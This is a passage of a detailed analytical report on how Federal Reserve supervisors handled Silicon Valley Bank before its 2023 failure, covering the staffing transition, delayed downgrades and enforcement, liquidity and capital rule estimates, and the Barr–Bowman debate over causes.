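The hand-over was the Federal Reserve's best chance to correct the shortage, because the large-bank portfolio came with a dedicated team. But the Federal Reserve had no written plan for moving a bank between portfolios. Silicon Valley Bank was the first to make the move since the Dodd-Frank Act's enhanced prudential standards took effect, and one Board official said there was no playbook. The bank itself had hired a consultant in 2020 to assess whether it was ready for large-bank supervision.

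When the hand-over began in February 2021, the regional team was still completing its annual ratings. The two sides agreed that it would finish them and that the new team would take over in July. Large-bank managers took part in internal discussions about the bank in early 2021, but the Federal Reserve OIG found no evidence that large-bank examiners had joined any examination before the transfer. Hiring proceeded as follows:

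| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| December 2020 | The bank's assets exceed $100 billion |
| 9 March 2021 | San Francisco asks the Board for 12 more staff, which would make a team of 20 |
| 24 March 2021 | It begins recruiting a team leader |
| May 2021 | The Board approves six of the posts, for 2021 |
| June 2021 | The Board approves the other six, for 2022; San Francisco chooses the team leader |
| August 2021 | San Francisco appoints two senior managers; the first liquidity examination begins |
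| December 2021 | The Board issues an internal guide for new large-bank teams |
| August 2022 | The supervisory and risk teams are fully staffed |

The request for staff came early under the rules, since the bank's four-quarter average had not yet officially reached the $100 billion threshold. But half the posts went into the following year's budget, and recruiting took time. The bank's assets grew by another $50 billion between June 2021 and August 2022. In its new guide, the Board told Reserve Banks to set up such teams as promptly as possible but gave no time limit.

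The official reviews do not clearly agree on the final number. The Federal Reserve counts 15 full-time employees on the dedicated team in December 2022, against the 20 that San Francisco had requested. It also mentions five people on a financial resilience team, but does not say whether they were additional to the 15. If they were, the total would be 20, which would fit the inspector general's statement that staffing was complete by August.

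Even inside the large-bank portfolio, the bank was a low priority. *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, describes a September 2022 presentation to the committee of senior officials who lead supervision across the System. It showed Silicon Valley Bank's parent in "cohort 4", the lowest category for examination resources, although supervisors had downgraded the bank a month earlier. Supervisors also left the bank out of the portfolio's 2022 comparison of liquidity practices and began its first such review in January 2023.

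The new team spent far more time on the bank, but in 2022 it concentrated on governance, internal audit and risk management. Team members proposed a detailed review of interest-rate risk but put those other problems first. They eventually scheduled the review for May 2023, but the bank failed that March.

### The fear of "pulling forward" the rules

Large-bank examiners could have visited earlier, but the worry about "pulling forward" the enhanced standards helped keep them away. One interviewee described a constant "tug of war" with the industry, in which supervisors tried to prepare firms but felt they were imposing requirements too early. The Federal Reserve OIG agreed that supervisors should not hold a bank to rules that do not yet apply to it, but thought large-bank staff should have been assessing Silicon Valley Bank's condition and readiness.

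Examiners can warn a bank with $90 billion in assets that its stress tests would fail the standard for $100 billion banks, without requiring it to meet that standard. Banks take an examiner's opinion seriously even when it carries no formal penalty, so the bank may still feel bound by the warning. That is a good reason to word the warning carefully, but only a weak reason to keep examiners away from the bank.

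The new team's first liquidity examination shows that supervisors could have done most of this work earlier. In May 2021, the regional team's report had called the bank's liquidity management strong. Large-bank examiners began their own review in August, and on 2 November they issued six supervisory findings on liquidity, including weaknesses in the design of the bank's stress tests and in how it grouped its depositors. They relied partly on a 2012 guidance letter on stress testing for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The letter had therefore applied to Silicon Valley Bank for years, and regional examiners could have made much the same assessment in 2019 without applying any rule early.

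One Reserve Bank official suggested bringing in large-bank expertise when a growing bank reaches $75 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank's parent reached that size at the end of March 2020, almost a year before the San Francisco Fed requested more staff. Examiners brought in then could have questioned the bank's investment strategy before it carried out most of it. But the pandemic pause began that same month, so they might have had to cancel their visit.

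The inspector general's second finding was that the Board and the San Francisco Reserve Bank had not managed the transition effectively. Slow staffing and poor coordination had left gaps in supervision and an inaccurate picture of the bank's condition. The inspector general's fourth recommendation was to issue formal guidance with a timeline for setting up the new team, and to involve large-bank staff earlier, for example through joint reviews. The Board agreed and set the same deadline of December 2024. In April 2023, the Federal Reserve's own reviewers had proposed a similar measure, a "portfolio entrance exam" for banks growing quickly towards stricter supervision.

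### Who checked the supervisors?

Every year, Board staff grade each Reserve Bank's supervision as "Strong", "Effective", "Marginally Effective" or "Requires Improvement". San Francisco never received either of the lower two grades in these years:

| Year | Regional programme | Large-bank programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Strong (one grade for both) | Strong (one grade for both) |
| 2019 | Effective | Effective |
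| 2020 | Strong | Effective |
| 2021 | Strong | Effective |
| 2022 | Effective | Strong |

The regional programme received its best grades for 2020 and 2021. In 2020, its examiners spent less time on Silicon Valley Bank while the bank grew by more than 60 percent. Each grade covers all the firms in a portfolio, and San Francisco may have earned its grades by supervising most of those firms well. But in the assessment for 2022, Board staff specifically praised its handling of Silicon Valley Bank. They called the planning for the hand-over effective and agile, and said that the new team had shown superior ability.

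The grades may have mainly reflected how faithfully San Francisco carried out the Board's own programme. The Federal Reserve OIG found that San Francisco had met every requirement on how often to examine the bank. One Board official said San Francisco was supposed to follow BETR, which did not allow for as much work as the bank needed. If so, a Reserve Bank could earn a good grade by following instructions that were wrong for one of its largest banks.

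The graders had also taken part in the decisions they were judging. Board staff approved the extra posts and had a say in the bank's ratings, and then graded San Francisco's work. The Federal Reserve's reviewers saw a potential conflict of interest in this, because people at a Reserve Bank may defer to colleagues who will later grade them. Board staff also had little reason to mark down a hand-over they had helped to run.

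Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco from January 2019. Federal Reserve policy bars Reserve Bank directors from supervisory matters and from seeing confidential information about banks. No one the inspector general interviewed reported a case in which Becker's position had influenced supervision. Officials considered removing him while discussing a downgrade, but kept him on because his departure might have revealed Silicon Valley Bank's condition to the market.

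The inspector general was more independent, but it is required to review a bank's supervision only after a failure causes a large loss. It can choose to look at supervision earlier, as it did with the BETR models in December 2022. By then Silicon Valley Bank had outgrown the model, and it failed before supervisors had finished making the changes.

The Federal Reserve's own staff wrote its April 2023 review. *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Federal Reserve's announcement of a new inquiry, describes that earlier review as expedited and limited in scope. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had long called for an independent review, and an outside firm, Starling, is now leading it.

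## Why did action take so long once the weaknesses were known?

The large-bank team took over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in July 2021 and found serious weaknesses within four months. The bank stayed open for another 493 days, but its supervisors never forced it to change course. They spent about nine months building the case for a downgrade and most of the remaining time drafting an agreement that nobody signed. They concentrated on how the bank managed its risks, while its held-to-maturity bonds lost an average of nearly $1.2 billion in market value a month in 2022.

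The Federal Reserve published many of its letters to the bank after the failure because it judged that the public interest outweighed confidentiality. The main events were these:

| Date | Event | Days before the bank closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity | 493 |
| November 2021 | Officials postpone the 2021 ratings instead of downgrading governance | about 480 |
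| 31 May 2022 | Examiners issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit | 283 |
| June 2022 | Surveillance staff in Washington flag the bank's unrealised losses | about 270 |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors send the downgrade letter | 205 |
| 15 November 2022 | Examiners issue a finding on interest-rate models | 115 |
| 1 December 2022 | The supervisory team sends its "recession readiness" memo | 99 |
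| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Board of Governors | 24 |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank closes; the memorandum of understanding is still a draft | 0 |

On the day it closed, the bank had 31 open findings from the Federal Reserve, 12 of them graded urgent ("matters requiring immediate attention"). Thirteen of the 31 were about technology and data security, six about liquidity and only one about interest-rate risk. The oldest dated from June 2019.

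### The postponed downgrade

In November 2021, examiners found basic weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity. They thought its main stress scenario was too mild and relied on comparisons with banks that were too different. The bank did not separate its deposits finely enough to tell which customers might leave first. Its emergency funding plan relied on sources of cash that it had not properly tested. This last weakness was only partly fixed when the bank failed, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

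That autumn the new team was also preparing the bank's ratings for 2021. It considered grading the parent company "Deficient-1" for governance and controls, which would normally have led to an enforcement action. But the regional team had rated the bank satisfactory overall, and its liquidity strong, as recently as May. The new team discussed the problem with Reserve Bank staff, Board staff and the committee that compares large banks across the Federal Reserve System. Together they decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade. Board staff waived the requirement to issue the 2021 ratings on time. The Federal Reserve OIG describes this as a six-month deferral, but the ratings letter went out nine months later.

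In interviews with the Federal Reserve's reviewers, many people gave similar reasons for the delay. They felt that supervisors had to prove a bank deserved a worse rating, that policymakers had been stressing due process for several years, and that overturning a recent rating was awkward. No written policy required more evidence, but staff said they now gathered more than they used to before issuing a finding or proposing an enforcement action.

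The regional examiners had looked at the bank's liquidity only briefly, so their old rating was weak evidence about it. The new team still had to start from that rating and explain why it disagreed. The regional examiners' own reports did not support their ratings very well either. In March 2019 they issued a finding on liquidity risk management and, in the same report, gave liquidity the top rating. In May 2021 they wrote that managers had been reactive in identifying some risks, yet rated management satisfactory. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought the examiners' comments in the 2021 report could have justified a 3, one step below satisfactory.

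Supervisors had already abandoned one enforcement action before the hand-over was complete. In February 2021, after examining the bank's information technology, the regional team told managers that it was pursuing the action. It also considered lowering the management rating to 3. The team then learned that the Board's lawyers would have to review the memorandum because the parent had more than $50 billion in assets. After talking to Board staff and the California regulator, officials decided to monitor the bank's progress instead. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had dropped the memorandum because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve OIG called this a missed opportunity. The decision probably also made the new team's work harder that autumn, because a management rating of 3 would have been much easier to build on than a 2.

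### What the urgent findings asked for

The extra evidence came from an examination of governance and risk management that began in March 2022. On 31 May the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and the California regulator sent the results to the bank's directors in a joint letter. The criticisms were severe:

- The directors had not held senior managers accountable when internal limits, audits and earlier examinations pointed to weaknesses, and managers' pay was not linked to risk management.
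- The bank had assessed the gaps in its risk management in 2020 and was having to do so again more than two years later.
- The directors' risk committee had not held private sessions with the chief risk officer.
- Internal auditors had left the independent risk function out of their plans for 2020 and 2021, despite signs that it was weak.

The letter contained three matters requiring immediate attention, none of them about the bond portfolio. The bank had until 31 August to respond, mostly with plans. Directors had to plan how they would oversee senior managers. Managers and internal auditors each had to compare their work with the standards for large banks and plan how to close the gaps. Even for the most urgent kind of finding, the bank therefore had three months to say how it would fix its problems, and the repairs could take much longer.

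The bank responded by hiring risk staff who had worked at large banks. Its chief risk officer had left in April, after examiners and the bank's own leaders concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a large bank, but the search for a permanent successor took until December. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation but chose not to because the bank was actively searching. The Federal Reserve's reviewers saw this as an example of supervisors' wider habit of giving the bank credit for progress when they should have measured how far it still was from an acceptable standard.

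The same reviewers thought that supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action at this point, with "compensating controls", which are temporary protections while a bank makes slower repairs. These might have included limits on how much risk the bank could take, or an independent review by an outside firm. Supervisors instead finished the postponed ratings, presented them to the directors on 21 July and sent the letter on 17 August. They rated the parent's governance and controls "Deficient-1" and downgraded the bank's management and overall ratings from 2 to 3. They downgraded the bank's liquidity rating only from 1 to 2, which still meant satisfactory.

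### Seven months of drafting

Supervisors told the bank in the August letter that they planned a memorandum of understanding, but they had not finished it when the bank failed. According to the Federal Reserve's review, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, they had spent more than seven months on it, slowed by the need for coordination and the desire for consensus.

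Each agency had a legitimate reason to take part in the drafting. California had chartered the bank, for example, and the Board had to keep enforcement consistent across the country. But the Federal Reserve also found that officials had delayed the draft while they considered whether upcoming examinations might add to it. Examinations continued, and in the second half of 2022 and January 2023 supervisors issued findings on cybersecurity, trust services, internal models and outside suppliers. On 10 March the draft was about to go back to the California regulator for another review.

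The unsigned draft is public as the Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023). It covers the board, risk management, internal audit, information technology, outside suppliers and liquidity. In each area, the bank would have had 90 days to submit a written plan. Once supervisors approved a plan, the bank would have had ten days to adopt it and would then have reported progress every quarter.

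Much of the memorandum repeated what supervisors had already requested. In November 2021 they had asked for a plan to improve liquidity management, and in May 2022 they had asked for plans on the board, risk management and internal audit. The memorandum would have made these demands firmer, because supervisors could have rejected a plan and the bank could not have changed an approved one without their permission. But it had no section on interest-rate risk, and it did not require the bank to raise capital or hold more cash.

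### Watching processes while losses grew

The inspector general's third finding was that examiners should have looked closely at how rising interest rates were affecting the bank's bonds. They had several warnings. The Board's own risk and surveillance staff, who look for trouble across many banks, had listed rising rates as a risk since late 2020. In June 2022 the surveillance staff named Silicon Valley Bank's parent as one of the firms with the largest unrealised losses. They cautioned that firms with many held-to-maturity bonds might have to sell at a loss if depositors left. They also put the company on a watch list, with a high estimated chance of a downgrade.

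In the August ratings letter, examiners nevertheless described the bank's balance sheet as a source of comfort. They noted that 64 percent of its assets were in cash and fixed-income securities, and that the government or its agencies backed almost all of the securities. This was true, but the letter did not account for how rising interest rates were reducing the securities' value.

The Federal Reserve OIG attributes the lapse to the habits of large-bank supervision. People it interviewed said that large-bank examiners tend to focus more on risk management and its processes than on financial results. A few months before its results turned bad, Silicon Valley Bank therefore moved from regional examiners who trusted those results to examiners who concentrated on its processes. In late 2022 the Board trained examiners of community and regional banks to assess banks when interest rates are rising,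 and then issued them guidance. The OIG found no equivalent for large-bank examiners.

Examiners could also have learned a good deal from the bank's own risk measures. Banks commonly use two of them for interest-rate risk. One estimates how a change in rates would affect the next year's interest income. The other, called economic value of equity, is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. A rough formula shows how sensitive it is to rates:

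change in economic value ≈ −(asset duration × assets − liability duration × liabilities) × change in yields

Deposits are liabilities, but a current account has no maturity date, so the bank has to assume how long customers will leave their money there. Suppose a bank has $200 billion in assets with an average duration of four years, and $185 billion in liabilities with an assumed duration of two. If yields rise by one percentage point, its economic value falls by about $4.3 billion. If the bank instead assumes that deposits will stay longer, and raises the duration of its liabilities to three years, the estimated loss drops to about $2.5 billion without the bank selling any bonds.

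In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption about its deposits. The change temporarily brought its economic-value measure back within the bank's own limits, which it had exceeded for most of the time since September 2020. The Federal Reserve's reviewers found little support for the new assumption. Managers had discussed it with supervisors in January, and supervisors recorded no objection. Examiners had seen the breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but they either raised no finding or proposed milder steps, such as a written advisory.

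By the time examiners issued their finding on 15 November 2022, the bank's interest income was falling, although its models had predicted that higher rates would increase it. The examiners told the bank that the models' unreliable results had given it a false sense of safety, but they gave the finding the less urgent grade. They had also agreed to downgrade the bank's rating for sensitivity to market risk from 2 to 3, but were waiting to do so in the full ratings letter, due in the first quarter of 2023. When the bank failed, it still had a 2, the rating for banks that control their market risk adequately.

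Supervisors treated the bank's liquidity in much the same way. At the end of August 2022, the bank's own stress test showed it was about $18 billion short of the 30-day liquidity requirement, which had applied since July. Managers called the gap "operational", meaning the bank had enough bonds but could not turn them into cash fast enough, and supervisors accepted the description. In October managers changed some of the test's assumptions, which reduced the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to look at them in their 2023 review of large banks' liquidity.

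On 1 December the supervisory team sent senior officials in San Francisco and Washington a memo on how the bank would cope with a recession. They wrote that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure, and that clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year from their deposits and other balances with the company. They added that selling bonds to pay depositors could cause large losses. The memo was a good description of what happened in March. Yet the Federal Reserve found that supervisors had few concerns in January and February 2023 about how much liquidity the bank held. According to notes from a January meeting, the bank's liquidity rating could go up or down.

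The Board of Governors heard about the problem on 14 February, about eight months after its own surveillance staff had flagged Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses. In a presentation on rising rates, staff used the bank as an example and reported that those losses had equalled 110 percent of its capital at the end of September. They said they were still reviewing the matter. Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, later told senators he believed this presentation was the first he had heard of the bank's interest-rate risk, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr says first learned of risks at SVB* (2023).

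### Rules for escalation

The GAO's *Bank Supervision* (March 2024) examined the Federal Reserve's instructions on when to escalate. Examiners had ten factors to consider, including the number of open findings, how much they mattered to the bank's safety, and managers' willingness to fix problems. The instructions did not specify how many findings were too many or which ones counted as serious. Officials told the GAO that Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many findings as the average bank in the large-bank portfolio, but no rule made that number a reason to act. The GAO concluded that the procedures were often unclear and often lacked measurable criteria, which could have contributed to the delay.

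Officials defended the flexibility, saying that examiners need room to fit their response to each bank and that precise criteria could hinder them when a new kind of risk appears. The examiners of Silicon Valley Bank generally told the GAO that the procedures were clear and easy to apply, although a few wanted more detail. One asked what to do when a bank has fixed only part of a problem. The Federal Reserve nonetheless accepted the GAO's recommendation to make the procedures clearer and add measurable criteria.

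Clearer criteria would probably have helped most after the downgrade. Under the Federal Reserve's existing manual, a bank with an overall rating of 3 would typically face an informal action, but this rule did not help in November 2021 because officials postponed the rating. By August 2022 supervisors had the rating and had decided to act, so a deadline for finishing the memorandum could have saved months.

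A limit on how long a finding can stay open would have done little to speed up action on the bank's liquidity weaknesses. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider an enforcement action when a serious finding is still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, which for a large bank is usually about a year. Under a rule like this, the liquidity findings of November 2021 would have reached the limit in late 2022, after supervisors had already downgraded the bank. The rule would have applied to some of the older technology findings much sooner, but those had little to do with the run.

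The GAO also asked Congress to consider adding triggers to the prompt corrective action rules, whose existing triggers are based on capital. The new triggers could be based on interest-rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management, and would require supervisors to act before losses reduced the bank's capital. The GAO had asked regulators to consider such triggers in 2011, but they decided not to recommend them to Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to write early-intervention rules for large banking groups. The Federal Reserve proposed some in 2012 but never finished them.

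FDIC officials agreed that such triggers could help, but warned that measures chosen after one crisis might miss the causes of the next. At Silicon Valley Bank, a trigger based on a breach of the bank's own limit on economic value would have required supervisors to act in late 2020, before the bank bought most of its bonds, but the bank could have avoided it by changing its assumptions. A trigger based on market prices would be harder to avoid, but it would have come later, because the losses were still small at the end of 2021.

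### The supervisors' side

A downgrade has legal consequences. In September 2022 the Board formally told Silicon Valley Bank and its parent that they had lost their "well managed" status, and required the parent to enter into an agreement to correct its deficiencies. A bank can appeal against a downgrade, and the Federal Reserve has an ombudsman who handles complaints of retaliation, so supervisors need a record that will stand up to a challenge.

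Requiring evidence also protects banks from careless or hostile officials. To the bank, a new team that rejected the old team's ratings within a few months might simply have had different preferences. The evidence in November 2021 was mixed. A week after the liquidity findings, examiners reported that the bank's capital planning met the applicable guidance. Its earnings were at a record high, and its bond losses were still small.

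Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Many banks had large unrealised losses in 2022, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had dozens of other problems to follow. The inspector general acknowledged that it was judging the supervisors' decisions in hindsight.

These arguments are strong for the autumn of 2021, when waiting for a proper examination of governance was defensible, but much weaker for the following summer. By 31 May 2022 supervisors had told the directors in writing that the bank's risk management was not effective, so they no longer lacked evidence. Identifying the liquidity shortfall required even less judgement, because the bank's own test showed it. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought the bank was apparently breaking a rule, and concluded that an urgent finding ordering it to raise more liquidity would have been appropriate. According to the ABA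 Banking Journal, California's regulator concluded in May 2023 that neither it nor the Federal Reserve had made sure the bank fixed its problems quickly.

### What earlier action could have achieved

Starting the same memorandum nine months earlier would probably not have saved the bank. Suppose officials had agreed on the "Deficient-1" grade in mid-November 2021 and begun the memorandum at once. The real memorandum was still unfinished 232 days after supervisors presented the downgrade to the directors. At that pace, the earlier one would have been ready in July 2022 at best, and the bank's plans would have been due in October, by which time its unrealised losses already exceeded its capital. An earlier downgrade might have alarmed the directors into acting on their own, but after the real one the bank still waited until March 2023 to sell bonds and try to raise capital.

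An interest-rate review in early 2022 would have had a better chance of making a difference. At the end of 2021 the bank's total unrealised losses were about $1.6 billion, roughly a tenth of the equity it reported a year later, and it could have sold or hedged many of its bonds at a bearable cost. Instead, managers started removing hedges in March, when the governance examination began, and removed the last of them in July, when supervisors presented the downgrade. Examiners studying the bank's interest-rate risk at the time could have challenged this and asked why its economic-value measure was so often over the limit. They would have needed to finish by about the middle of the year for the review to matter.

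That would have been difficult, though. The new team was still hiring, and no specific regulation limited how much interest-rate risk a bank could take. SVB's managers were confident that rates would fall, so supervisors would probably have had to back their advice with an enforcement action. The team had put off the review until May 2023, according to the inspector general, or the third quarter of that year, according to the Federal Reserve.

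From July 2022 supervisors could have ordered the bank to close the gap in its liquidity test. To raise the extra $18 billion in cash, the bank would have had to arrange and test more ways of borrowing against its bonds, which might have given officials more time to manage the failure. The extra cash would not have covered the $142 billion that depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw over two days in March 2023.

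By November 2022 the bank needed new capital more than new plans, but strong action had become dangerous. The parent company's share price had recently fallen by almost 30 percent after an earnings call. A formal enforcement order would have been public, and an order to raise capital would have led the company to make much the same announcement that frightened its depositors the following March. Supervisors might have found a buyer or investors privately, but they would have had to start before anyone outside the bank was worried.

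## Was the cause looser rules, a change of policy tone or a cautious culture?

Few people deny that Silicon Valley Bank's own managers ruined it. Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision until October 2021, compared the managers to arsonists and the supervisors to firefighters. People disagree about why the supervisors did so little to stop the managers. Michael Barr, Quarles's successor, blamed looser rules and a less assertive policy stance in the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Michelle Bowman, who holds the post now, blames a culture of risk aversion and unclear authority, citing a review she commissioned from the consulting firm Starling.

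Each explanation implies a different remedy and suits the official who offers it. Barr favoured stricter rules for banks of this size. Bowman voted for the tailoring rule in 2019 as a Federal Reserve governor.

### Barr's case

The *Key Takeaways* chapter of Barr's review for the Federal Reserve says that the bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. It also says that supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and did not make it fix weaknesses quickly enough when they found them. Barr traced both supervisory failures to the Federal Reserve's own policy, because the 2018 law and the 2019 tailoring rule had reduced standards and a change in supervisory policy had made staff less assertive.

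The best evidence that looser rules were to blame is that large-bank examiners found basic weaknesses in the bank's liquidity management soon after they arrived. Under the old $50 billion threshold, a similar team would have taken over in about 2018, when the bank was roughly a quarter of its later size and had not yet bought most of its bonds. If managers had been made to fix their liquidity planning then, they might have grown the bank with better controls or grown it less.

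The bank would also have faced stress tests much earlier. The Federal Reserve calculates that its first capital plan would have been due in April 2019. The bank would have had to run its own tests twice a year, using scenarios that reflected its weaknesses. Because so many of its deposits came from one industry and so much of its money was in long-term bonds, it would have been hard to write an honest scenario that included neither a venture downturn nor a rise in interest rates.

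Barr acknowledged in his review that the old rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but wrote that they would probably have made the bank more resilient. Dennis Kelleher, who heads the advocacy group Better Markets, argued similarly in American Banker's *Conflating issues or missing the point?* that no single change caused the run, but that the bank would have taken less risk if policymakers had made none of the changes.

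Bankers replied that ordinary supervision should have been enough. Greg Baer, then president of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, said the review blamed the 2018 changes when its own evidence showed "fundamental misjudgments" by examiners, according to Kitco's *US Fed points finger at Trump-era rollback for SVB demise* (2023). A group led by Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, also thought supervisors should not have needed enhanced standards to catch the bank's elementary mistakes. This is a fair criticism of the examiners, but it does not fully answer Barr, because the rules helped determine which examiners the bank had and how many.

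### What the old rules would have required

Federal Reserve staff estimated how the bank would have measured up if Congress and the Board had kept the earlier rules. Two especially relevant rules were the full liquidity coverage ratio and the requirement that banks deduct unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds from their regulatory capital.

Both applied to a group with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure on its balance sheet. Silicon Valley Bank's parent never reached $250 billion, but its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020. The comparison therefore depends on its foreign business. As the Federal Reserve's reviewers acknowledge, managers might have kept that business small enough to avoid the rules.

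The liquidity ratio is a simple fraction:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

A bank under the full rule must keep the ratio at 100 percent or more. In the reduced version for some Category IV groups, regulators first multiply the expected outflows by 0.7, so those groups need fewer liquid assets. The reduced version would have applied to Silicon Valley Bank's group only from late 2023. The table gives the staff's estimates for selected months.

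| Date | Full ratio | Reduced ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March 2022 | 99.3% | 102.1% |
| 30 June 2022 | 89.5% | 101.8% |
| 30 September 2022 | 73.2% | 102.5% |
| 30 November 2022 | 97.0% | 102.4% |
| 30 December 2022 | 90.8% | 103.1% |
| 28 February 2023 | 82.6% | 102.5% |

The group would have failed the full test and passed the reduced one in all twelve months the staff examined. (The reduced figures are not the full ones divided by 0.7, probably because a group can count only part of its bank's surplus liquid assets, which would hold its ratio just above 100 percent.) Easing this rule therefore made a real difference to what the group had to hold.

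That difference was small compared with the run. To meet the full ratio, the group would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December 2022 and about $14 billion more in February 2023, plus any safety margin. Those shortfalls imply the formula allowed for outflows of $80 billion to $90 billion over 30 days. In March 2023 depositors withdrew, or were about to withdraw, $142 billion in two days.

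A better argument for the full ratio is that it might have stopped the run from starting. The group would have had to publish its ratio every quarter and periodically test whether it could turn its liquid assets into cash. Managers might have repaired the weakness earlier, under pressure from investors as well as supervisors. But publishing a ratio of 73 percent in autumn 2022 might have frightened depositors.

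The timing of the figures also weakens the case for the ratio. By the end of March 2022, the bank had already bought its bonds and reached its peak size, yet it was less than one percentage point short. The gap became alarming only that summer. In August supervisors already had a comparable warning, the $18 billion shortfall in the bank's own liquidity test, and they accepted the managers' explanation. The full ratio recovered to 97 percent in November, after the bank had greatly increased its wholesale borrowing. A bank can therefore improve its ratio by borrowing without making its depositors any less likely to withdraw their money at the same time.

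The old capital rule would have helped even less. Deducting the available-for-sale losses, as it required, would have cut the group's core capital by $1.9 billion and lowered its core capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent at the end of 2022, still above the 7 percent minimum, including the standard buffer. Most of the bank's losses were on held-to-maturity bonds, which the old rule also left out. Deducting those losses as well, at the same tax rate, would have lowered the ratio to about half a percent.

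A lower reported ratio might have prompted managers to raise capital earlier, as the Federal Reserve suggests. They might equally have classed more bonds as held to maturity so that future losses would not count towards the ratio. All these estimates apply the old rules to the bank as it was, and nobody can know what its managers would have done under those rules.

Quarles told a Hoover Institution conference that the old capital rules would not have made the bank any more stable, because it made few loans and was "awash in liquid assets", as American Banker reported. The capital figures largely support his view of the capital rules, but the bank would have failed the full liquidity ratio, so it did not have ample liquid assets for its kind of deposits.

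### The claim about policy tone

Barr's claim about policy tone is harder to test because it depends mainly on interviews. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had faced a higher burden of proof, which no written policy required, and had felt pressure to reduce burdens on firms. They had inferred these expectations from internal discussions and their superiors' behavior.

The Board also took two public steps in the same direction. In 2018 it issued "guidance on guidance", a statement of how supervisors' expectations differ from laws and rules. In April 2021 it made the statement's main principle, that guidance does not have the force of law, a formal rule. The principle was old, but it became a formal rule just before the new team based its liquidity findings on guidance letters.

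Barr defended his conclusion before Congress by citing interviews with staff at the San Francisco Fed, according to FedFin's *Fed, FDIC Stand Their Ground Under Withering GOP Assault*. Interviews are useful evidence of what staff believed, but supervisors who have just failed to prevent a bank failure have an obvious reason to blame their superiors, and these supervisors were talking to colleagues. The review is also inconsistent about how certain the conclusion is. *Key Takeaways*, its summary, states that the shift impeded effective supervision, while the chapter on supervision calls its effect on this bank "difficult to judge".

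Quarles called Barr's findings "obviously loopy". He says he asked supervisors to be more assertive about the most important risks. He also says he told staff at town hall meetings, including San Francisco's, to spend less time on routine administration and more on risks such as interest rates and liquidity. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, points out that the public cannot check this without a transcript or speaking notes.

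Quarles also slightly overstated his case when he argued that none of the bank's 31 open supervisory findings addressed its unhedged bonds or its reliance on uninsured deposits. One finding was about the bank's interest-rate models and another about how it grouped its depositors. But none required the bank to hold fewer long-term bonds or attract steadier deposits, so the list supports his complaint that supervisors had the wrong priorities. It does not show that his own message was clear. In 2018 he had said that changing the Federal Reserve's supervisory culture would be "the most consequential thing I do". If examiners misunderstood him, his message could still have contributed to the delay.

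Bowman also clears Quarles on the grounds that he left the post before 2022, when the bank's weaknesses were most apparent. She is right about the dates, but they are weaker evidence than she suggests, because staff do not change their habits as soon as a senior official leaves. Officials postponed the downgrade in November 2021, only a month after his departure, and interviewees linked that decision to policies of the previous several years.

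The later dates fit Barr's account less well. Barr, who wanted firmer supervision, became vice chair in July 2022, after the post had been vacant for months. Supervisors began the memorandum of understanding after the August downgrade and had still not finished it when the bank failed the following March. Either the effect of the earlier tone lasted long after he took office or something else was slowing supervisors down.

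The Federal Reserve's inspector general partly supports both sides. Davis Polk notes that the inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture under Quarles, and limited the effect of the 2018 changes to the years when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, says the same review found the tailoring rule to be a key contributing cause. The inspector general did list the lighter framework among the reasons regional supervision fell behind the bank's growth, but attributed the later delays mainly to slow staffing, poor coordination and the new team's focus on risk-management processes. Davis Polk's reading is closer to these findings, but the years of regional supervision include most of the period in which supervisors could have acted with little disruption.

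### Bowman's case

Bowman had argued for an outside review since June 2023. The ABA Banking Journal reported her complaint that the Federal Reserve's internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions". She announced the first results of Starling's work on 18 September 2026, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026).

*Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling found a "long-standing culture of risk aversion". Examiners believed it was safer for them personally to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Bowman concluded from this that the tailoring mandate had not caused the delays in supervisory action.

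A simplified example shows how these two problems can reinforce each other. Suppose an examiner thinks a bank will fail with probability p unless supervisors act. Being blamed for the failure would cost the examiner B, and being blamed for an unnecessary enforcement action would cost C. If n offices share the decision, and therefore the blame for waiting, an examiner who cares only about blame will propose action when:

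p × B ÷ n > (1 − p) × C

If B is 20 times C and the examiner decides alone, a 5 percent chance of failure is enough to justify proposing action. If four offices share the blame for a failure, but only the person who proposed the action is blamed for a false alarm, the chance must reach about 17 percent. This is true even if nobody is lazy or favours the bank. Real examiners also care about preventing failures, so the numbers only illustrate the incentive.

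This explanation fits the drafting of the memorandum well. Officials kept circulating the draft after August 2022, although they already had the rating they needed.

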